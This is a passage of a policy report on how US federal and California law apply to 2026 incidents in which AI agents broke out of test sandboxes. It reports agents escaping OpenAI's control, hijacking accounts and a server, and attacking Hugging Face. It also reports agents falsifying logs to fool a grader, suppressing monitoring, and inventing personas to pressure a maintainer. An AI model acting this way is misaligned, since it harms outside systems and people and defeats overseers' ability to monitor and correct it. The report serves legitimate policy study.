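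### Penalties and willingness to disclose

Companies may disclose less if they see disclosure lead to punishment. For example, OpenAI gave California its own count of more than 80 losses of control, and the state now includes that count in its complaint against the company.

Praise for candour also irritates people who think the company should never have created the danger. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," David Krueger of the advocacy group Evitable said after OpenAI's announcement, as Common Dreams reported. He has a point about blame, but a regulator who wants to hear about the next incident has to consider what the company expects to happen if it reports one.

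A simple model shows when a company would save money by concealing an incident. Disclosure costs the company R in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the company conceals the incident, there is a chance q that it comes out anyway, in which case the company pays R plus an extra penalty P for hiding it. Concealment then costs q × (R + P) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if P is greater than R × (1 − q) ÷ q. The amounts in the table are invented.

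| Chance that a concealed incident comes out | Extra penalty needed if disclosure costs $10 million | Extra penalty needed if disclosure costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $18 million |
| 25% | $30 million | $6 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

A fine for the breakout itself raises R and gives companies more reason to conceal it, while a fine for late or false reporting raises P and discourages concealment. Protection for whistleblowers and regular access for outside evaluators raise q. The Super Intelligence Force's warning takes the right approach here because it threatens companies for what they do after an incident. The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that Bessent also wants legal consequences for companies whose agents break out, which would raise R. Lawsuits also punish companies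 that confess, so people who prefer lawsuits to regulation cannot use this objection against regulation alone.

Two industries have tried different parts of this approach. In aviation, pilots can report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This lowers R. Nuclear regulators require immediate notice of serious events and keep inspectors at every plant, which raises q. Both systems produce reports, but neither is a controlled experiment. Nobody ran NASA's scheme with and without protection to see how many reports the protection added. Pilots also differ from AI companies, because a pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake and can lose a career by admitting it. An AI company has logs of the incident, and many employees and sometimes a victim can reveal it.

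Fear of punishment does not explain all of the silence in 2026 either. Google kept quiet about its three May cases although it had relatively little to be embarrassed about. A company that stays silent even when disclosure would do it little harm needs a duty to report as well as an assurance that it won't be punished.

A company that never looks for breakouts can't be penalized for concealing them, so a rule requiring companies to report breakouts would also have to require them to monitor test runs and keep the logs. With that requirement, and with penalties aimed mainly at concealment, the objection is much weaker against reporting rules, though it remains strong against automatic fines for every breakout.

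### Strict duties and dangerous tests

A related objection is that useful capability evaluations often have to run with a model's filters off. If the law makes developers responsible for everything that goes wrong in such tests, they may run fewer tests or easier ones. The model would be just as capable, and criminals might be the first to discover its abilities.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Capability evaluations remove some of those limits on purpose, so a court could treat a careful evaluator much like a careless developer, depending on how it interpreted "reasonable". That could discourage testing, especially since the company pays for the test and bears its legal risk, while much of the benefit of finding a danger early goes to everyone else.

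Legislators could respond by requiring the tests. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself is asking Congress for national testing standards and independent assessments. If tests were required, a company could not avoid a duty of care by skipping the evaluation, but it could still choose a weak one. It is much easier for an official to check that a test took place than to check whether the testers tried hard to find the model's limits. Independent evaluators would help if they could choose the tasks.

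Another response is to exempt testing from the law, as the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress partly does. An exemption protects useful research, but a broad one would also exclude the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Some tests should also be discouraged, and a rule could do this by penalising developers that run thousands of persistent agents on a server the agents have already taken over. Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September that it had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. It is useful to distinguish dangerous findings from poor containment. A developer that discovers an alarming ability inside a well-sealed sandbox should face no penalty for the discovery, but the fact that a run was a test is a poor excuse for ignoring an intrusion alarm. The objection is therefore persuasive against liability for whatever a test reveals or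 causes, but much less so against standards for how to run one.

### Law written after a shock

In a *Washington Examiner* column published before July, Londono warned against panic and argued that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before people understood its benefits. Londono also argued that an administration that answers every advance with heavier regulation hardly has a policy at all. This reasoning applies to any law that Congress writes because of a breakout, although the column was not a response to this one.

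Later disclosures give this argument some support, because the incidents were not much like July's. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in tests where no agent had to break out of anything. According to Mondaq, an agent in the most serious case tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure its maintainer. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A statute that defined incidents as sandbox escapes could exclude both the fake personas and the fake tip.

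Legislators can also go further than the evidence supports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. The Blaze reports that their proposal includes a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison for people who try to evade the ban. The July attack shows that existing agents can break into a company's servers, but it is weak evidence about the systems the ban addresses, which humans could not control at all.

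A law could avoid the first mistake by covering unauthorised effects on outside people or systems, whatever route the agent took. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants regulation that "can evolve as the technology does", which in practice means letting an agency update the details. That reduces the risk of a law built around one server, but it gives officials more discretion, which people who distrust regulators will not see as an improvement.

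Londono argued that if the administration gave up its light-touch approach, it would probably impose even harsher rules once more powerful models arrived. Waiting to make rules would not remove that risk, because a worse accident could also produce a harsher law, and legislators would have less experience to guide them. Congress also has time to draft carefully, since the new Congress sits in January, about six months after the July attack, and any bill faces a president who has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed. The objection is a strong argument against tailoring a law to the attack or using it to justify a ban, but it is not a reason for legislators to ignore the attack.

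### Who gains from compliance costs?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Bessent warned in September that large laboratories must not achieve it, "because that will stop innovation". Townhall argues that an expensive federal regime could drive out smaller companies and open-source models, while the largest developers used their money and connections to survive. It adds that the large companies could then respond to any accident by saying they had followed the rules.

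Any rule with a large fixed cost takes a greater share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. If a licence costs $5 million a year to obtain and keep, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Townhall gives no estimate of what any current proposal would cost, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A law that applied only to developers spending more than a set amount on computing would protect the smallest companies, but it would do less for a mid-sized challenger just above the threshold. The need for permission may also matter more than the cost of paperwork, because a large company can wait months for an official's decision more easily than a start-up that needs revenue from its first model. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (April 2026) criticised a Hawley bill that would make developers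 submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. On Reason's reading, the department could also nationalise the technology if it judged certain dangers likely enough.

The suspicion about motives is reasonable but proves little. A company might ask for the same rules either to harm its rivals or to be careful without losing ground to them. The details of the request are more informative. OpenAI's list includes testing standards, security protections and incident reporting for advanced AI, all of which would burden OpenAI itself. But FedScoop also reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI, which is much closer to the "blank check on liability" that Bessent accuses the laboratories in general of seeking. As FedScoop describes his September plan, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, and such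 a waiver would not excuse a company whose model attacked someone.

Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Infobae notes that Nvidia's growth depends on continued sales of AI systems, which new rules could slow. Hugging Face hosts the open models that a licensing regime might restrict. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but it would be inconsistent to discount only the arguments of companies that ask for rules.

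Companies can also capture an arrangement that has no binding rules. Under the White House accord, each company is to hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the results. According to MeriTalk, Casar objects to relying only on auditors that the companies pay. An auditor who can lose a client by writing a harsh report is in a weak position whether the audit is voluntary or compulsory, so who chooses and pays the auditor matters to anyone worried about capture. The risk of capture is a strong argument against licences and lengthy approvals, but a weak one against a duty to report breakouts, which is a small burden unless a company has many of them.

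### China and open models

Cruz's argument is about competition with China. In September, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, he said that most technology leaders put the United States about six months ahead of China. If the government shut down the American industry, he argued, China would catch up in six months, take a large lead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, from the office of Rep. Liccardo, a Democrat, sets out his similar view that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

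The six-month figure is Cruz's account of what executives believe, and he cited no measurement. Trump said the same month that the United States was "leading by a lot". The investor Ricky Ho, quoted by Common Dreams in July, thought Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed China advancing at an extraordinary pace. These impressions differ, and the size of the lead would depend on which ability one measured.

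Even if Cruz's figure is right, it applies more to pauses than to rules in general. The table below shows illustrative delays for the case where Chinese developers do not slow down at all.

| Delay to American development | Share of a 180-day lead lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days, to investigate an alarm | About 1% |
| 14 days, to repair a test environment | About 8% |
| 90 days, for a review that stops other work | 50% |
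| 180 days, for a general pause | 100% |

A release review delays development less if the company can train its next model in the meantime. If every release waits 90 days but training continues, American products reach the market 90 days late, and the delay does not grow with each model. The delays add up if each new training run has to wait for approval of the last model. People on both sides often treat a release review and a halt to training as if they caused the same delay.

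Casar replies that a pause would slow China as well, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. He wants to combine the pause with an enforceable treaty. If he is right about the training, Cruz's scenario becomes less likely, because developers who depend on American models could catch up but would find it harder to pull far ahead. Casar does not quantify that dependence, and it would presumably shrink as Chinese laboratories improved. China would also have to agree to his treaty, and an American law cannot make it do so.

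Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the objection harder to answer. Once a foreign developer publishes one, an American law cannot recall it. Huang said at Dreamforce that open models had grown from about 30% of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70%. He has a commercial interest in that growth, and share of use does not measure how capable the models are. But if the figure is roughly right, rules covering only the big closed laboratories would miss much of what people run.

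Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to decipher its attackers' encrypted actions, and Delangue responded to OpenAI's disclosure by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A rule that kept capable open models off the American market could leave the next victim with worse tools, while attackers could still download such models from abroad.

These are weak arguments against rules for testing. In July, an American company's agents attacked servers belonging to another company, Hugging Face, and the harm would have been the same if every Chinese laboratory had been equally careless. The administration also has a foreign-policy reason to want companies to report breakouts. According to The Blaze, Bessent hopes to set up an "incident line" with China for emergencies, but American officials could warn Beijing only about incidents that companies had reported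 to them.

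## What federal law and agencies can already do

President Trump was partly right when he said the Justice Department and the FBI already amount to regulation of AI. Several federal laws apply to some part of the July attack, and one federal department had shut down access to a frontier model a month earlier. But nobody wrote these laws with AI tests in mind, and most apply only after an intrusion.

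### Computer crime without a human hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, applies to companies as well as individuals and protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Violators face criminal penalties, and victims can sue. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' conduct at Hugging Face would probably have fallen under the act if a person had done it.

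The difficulty is that no person did. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reviews the provisions that might apply. The main ones require the following.

| Provision of the CFAA | Act | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | None beyond obtaining information |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands | Intent to cause damage |
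| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness about damage |

An AI model is not a legal person, so a court would have to find that OpenAI's staff had the required intent. They meant the agents to hack practice software inside the test, which is different from meaning them to enter another company's servers. No employee chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack until it was over.

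Cohen and colleagues argue that the recklessness provision offers a way around this, because running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside could be reckless disregard of a known risk. That fairly describes what OpenAI did, but the provision as they quote it covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional, as when someone breaks into a system on purpose and carelessly crashes it.

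The precedents have the same limit, because each involved a deliberate act. Schneier asks why the government is not charging OpenAI, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1991, a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage. Morris did not mean to cause the damage, but he wrote the program to get into other people's machines. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had chosen to send the update. OpenAI's staff made no comparable choice about Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of intent.

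One possibility is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming the truth can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could matter here. There were warnings in this case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts. From May 13, the agents used these accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in.

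OpenAI seems to have missed what that activity meant, and its staff investigated the June alarm but misjudged it. This looks more like carelessness than choosing not to know. A developer that repeated the July set-up now would have a weaker excuse. In Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), lawyers make a similar point about negligence, saying that more frequent incidents would make the next one easier to call foreseeable.

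A recent appeals court ruling helps some developers but probably not OpenAI. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user gives the agent a task, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. In July, OpenAI was both developer and user, so it cannot attribute the access to a customer. But the ruling concerned agents that did what their users wanted, and the July agents had gone beyond their assignment.

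Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under the CFAA to recover its losses and obtain a court order against the company. A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, which would help if the facts were in doubt, but Hugging Face would still have to show intent because it must prove a violation of the act. An ordinary negligence claim would not require intent. Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, so whether anyone sues may depend on what Nvidia wants from its relationship with OpenAI.

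Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a September 9 letter that the conduct "could be considered a federal crime" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews, reports that somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI knew of the attack, and that the bureau declined to comment. Prosecutors appear to have announced no charges against OpenAI by the start of December.

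The act may still affect how companies test. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document every decision to reduce safety controls, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it, because such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. This contradicts the usual advice not to write dangers down. But if the sandbox is inadequate, documenting it well protects the developer more than it protects the next company in Hugging Face's position.

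### Reporting to the cyber agency and to investors

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirement will not take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a rule. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Until then, private companies can report to CISA voluntarily, though other federal rules already require some of them, such as defence contractors, to report incidents.

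CISA's 2024 draft rule would require a covered company to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened. The rule would cover companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they are small businesses. One security executive estimates in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. CISA could subpoena information and go to court to enforce the subpoenas.

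OpenAI would almost certainly be large enough and would probably count as an information technology company. Hugging Face's status is less clear. It was independent in July and may have qualified as a small business, but as part of Nvidia it probably would not. The final text could change both answers, since Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that industry and Congress have objected to the draft's breadth and that CISA has not revealed how it will respond.

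If the draft had been in force in July and had covered both companies, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack on its servers by about July 16, the day it told the public. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of the package server on July 5. If that takeover counted as a substantial incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

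But filing a report would not have required OpenAI to keep its tests switched off, and CISA could not have ordered it to. CIRCIA also depends on companies noticing incidents in their own systems. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed, so their 72-hour reporting period would not have started until Anthropic told them. As these lawyers describe it, the draft also does not create a separate duty for a developer whose model has attacked someone else.

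Securities law covers fewer companies and is meant to inform investors. A publicly traded company must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible share offering in July, so this duty did not apply to it. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to disclose breakouts that could affect their value, but a breakout that revealed a serious safety problem and cost little to repair might not qualify. Nvidia, which now owns Hugging Face, is publicly traded, but a breach of the same size may not be material to a company that large.

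### The FTC and the meaning of reasonable care

On September 30 a senior Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

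The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices by most companies. In a deception case, it would compare what OpenAI told customers about its safety with what the company did, which is presumably why the agency wants the marketing material. The FTC would have little basis for a deception case against a company that promised nothing about its internal tests.

Unfairness is probably the stronger claim, because it does not depend on a promise. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's users had no way to avoid the attack, but they suffered little reported harm, and OpenAI could argue that capability evaluations have large public benefits. The FTC would have a better case if it challenged the decision to resume tests after July 5, because doing so with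 a weak sandbox added danger without adding much knowledge.

The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. It has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. It could also require reasonable measures for sandboxes, but it has not yet explained what reasonable containment would be, so developers have to guess. A court might also reject the FTC's definition.

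The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm from the resulting hacks. That is his opinion, not a rule, and the probe seems to have produced no public case by early December. If it leads to one, the usual remedy would be an order setting out how the company must run its security. The FTC can fine a company that breaks such an order, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair practices.

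### The Commerce Department's tests and licences

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest thing the federal government has to a specialist examiner of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The center can publish guidance and test models that developers choose to share, but it cannot demand a model or its logs, stop a run, or fine anyone.

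NIST has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agreements do not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. They also seem poorly suited to the July breakout, since OpenAI never planned to release the research model that most of the agents ran on.

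The same department has a much stronger power in export control, which it used in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, or face criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the limits on Fable 5's hacking abilities. Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, the company switched both models off for all customers the same day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

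Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department had lifted the controls by July 1, still without an explanation. The episode suggests that Washington already has some binding power over frontier models. But it is a poor model for a safety rule, because export law governs who may receive a technology. A similar order to OpenAI in June might have kept foreign staff away from the research model, but it would not have repaired the package server. In a complaint quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

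### What the executive orders bind

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use it to direct how agencies use powers that Congress has given them, but it cannot by itself create a new duty for a company.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, dated June 2, gave agencies until August 1 to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role.

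All of this is voluntary for developers. Under the order, its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval. But the order does not change other laws, which is how the Commerce Department was able to impose a licence on Anthropic ten days later. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. That may lead to more investigations, but prosecutors still have to prove intent.

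The framework was not due until after the July attack, and it probably would not have covered the attack anyway, because it applies to models being prepared for release. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps, such as developers who decline to take part and reviews that are too short to find the danger.

In December 2025, Trump signed a separate order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It binds federal agencies, not the states. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so the order did not prevent California from suing OpenAI in November.

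The president's September 29 order has less to do with safety. It directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in many of their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

### Senator Hawley's questions and the Super Intelligence Force

Congress can also investigate without passing a law. Senator Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on September 9 with 16 questions and a deadline of October 1. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing and requested every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The public has no count of these breakouts, and a full answer would provide much of one.

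Hawley relied on the METR review for his charge that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the review did not establish when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's account of the June alarm supports his charge better than the review does.

As far as the record shows, no public result had followed by the start of December. OpenAI first responded by pointing to the detailed report it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Representative Casar had earlier asked for internal logs by August 24. OpenAI replied a week late, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs. A committee subpoena can carry a penalty, unlike a letter from a member of Congress, but a chair or a majority must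 be willing to issue it.

That may change in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Lau and colleagues report that the new majority plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to quickly investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress, but as an informal group it cannot compel companies to answer.

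In the executive branch, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), describes its job as coordination. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. It has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. According to press accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

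The Force can recommend such a duty but cannot create it. When it told companies in October to report incidents, no general law required them to do so. Its influence comes from its members. Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas, and companies have reason to take a request from his colleagues seriously.

### No federal standard for the sandbox

For preventing a breakout, the useful test is what an official could have done at each stage in June and July.

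| Date | Event at OpenAI | What federal law offered |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the network | No duty to stop the run or tell anyone outside |
| July 5 | Staff find the package server under unknown control | A possible duty to report by July 8, if CIRCIA's draft rule had been in force |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume | An unfairness case by the FTC in theory, but the agency had no way to know |
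| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | A criminal investigation, once someone called the FBI |
| After July 21 | OpenAI has accepted responsibility | Lawsuits, subpoenas and questions from Congress |

The government had the least power over the test itself, where it could have done the most good. None of these laws defines an adequate sandbox for a hacking test, specifies when a developer must end a run, or requires approval for a restart. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. Such an offence would avoid the CFAA's intent problem, but developers would still not know in advance what the law required of a sandbox.

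The FTC could come closest to setting a standard under existing law. If it won or settled a case against OpenAI, its order could require isolated test networks, live monitoring and outside checks. Anthropic, Google and Meta might copy those measures to avoid similar cases, but the order would bind only OpenAI.

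## How state AI laws apply to a breakout in testing

California already had a law for frontier models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though Congress had not passed one. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

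The wording of SB 53 mostly supports him, but whether one of its four categories of incident applies is less clear than his answer suggests. A company can also violate the act without having an incident to report.

### Which companies and models SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about four months to reach that total. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers face the act's civil penalties.

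OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, cited outside analysts who thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI has also published the safety framework that the act requires of large developers. It is reasonable to assume that both models in the July attack exceeded the threshold, given how capable they are, but this is less certain because OpenAI does not appear to have said how much computing power went into them.

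### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of the act depends on its two-part definition of catastrophic risk. One part requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

The other part is what the model does. It must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
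- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The July agents did two of these things. Hundreds of them escaped OpenAI's control to carry out a cyberattack that nobody was overseeing. However, the reported damage at Hugging Face was far below the required $1 billion. Stolen code and data could count towards that amount because property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share value does not.

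### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | Harm required | July facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or changing or copying them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury | Not met |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, on the natural reading | Limited damage at Hugging Face | Not met |
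| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | Not met |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None | Some agents falsified their logs | Arguable |

The breakout injured no one, so it does not count under the provisions on stolen weights or loss of control. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as a model evades control, so any resulting harm counts, however small. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the numerical thresholds in the definition nearly pointless.

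The legislature chose to require injury. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments in September 2025 narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The act's whistleblower protections still use a broader version of one category, in which stolen weights count if they lead to property damage. If the loss-of-control category had included unauthorised access to another company's computers, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack.

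Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and as the bill's author he is not a neutral judge of what it would have achieved. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

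### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category does not require anyone to be hurt. It applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

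The falsified logs that Wijk and colleagues found are good evidence of deceptive techniques. The agents meant to fool a grader they imagined was reading their transcripts. Such a grader is a form of monitoring, but OpenAI had never switched one on. The act covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" monitoring, which seems to describe the purpose of the deception rather than its result. On that reading, a failed or misdirected attempt would count, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that a model can't subvert monitoring that was never active.

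The agents also subverted real controls. In June they obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server. Using someone else's credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense, because it means posing as that person to a computer. Exploiting a software flaw is harder to call deceptive. No court has decided which of these acts count as deception.

The act's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category, and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the ExploitGym runs to elicit attacks on practice software, not to find out whether agents would falsify their logs. The exception would clearly cover a test in which researchers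 invite a model to disable its own monitoring and watch what it does.

OpenAI could argue for a broader reading of the exception, since it had switched off the filters and asked its models to defeat security controls. But the exception still would not cover the agents that misused the package server in May, because they were in training runs. The act exempts certain evaluations and does not mention training.

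The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. California could point out that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company also treated the attack as evidence that capable agents can now get past technical barriers when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI could answer that the act addresses the manner of the deception, not the attack as a whole. Small trials against an automated grader are weak evidence of a coming $1 billion loss.

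The act does not define a "material" increase either. Suppose an incident raises the estimated yearly chance of such a loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimate is ten times higher but still only 0.1%, and a court could find the increase material or immaterial without contradicting the text.

A case against OpenAI for failing to report the July attack would therefore probably fail, most likely on the risk condition. But Snow gave his answer 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the logs. The office's view would not bind a court, and only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

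A later case may fit the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Lawyers would still have to argue over whether the agents used deception and how much the risk had increased.

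A duty to report would not have prevented the July attack. Even if the package server takeover that staff found on July 5 had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report would not have been due until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### Has any company filed a report?

No company is publicly known to have reported a 2026 breakout to the state under SB 53. Mission Local writes that the act also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

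The public might not know if a company had filed an incident report. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of them until January 1, 2027. That summary will be anonymised and will include only incidents that meet the act's definition, so it may omit all the breakouts in this year's news.

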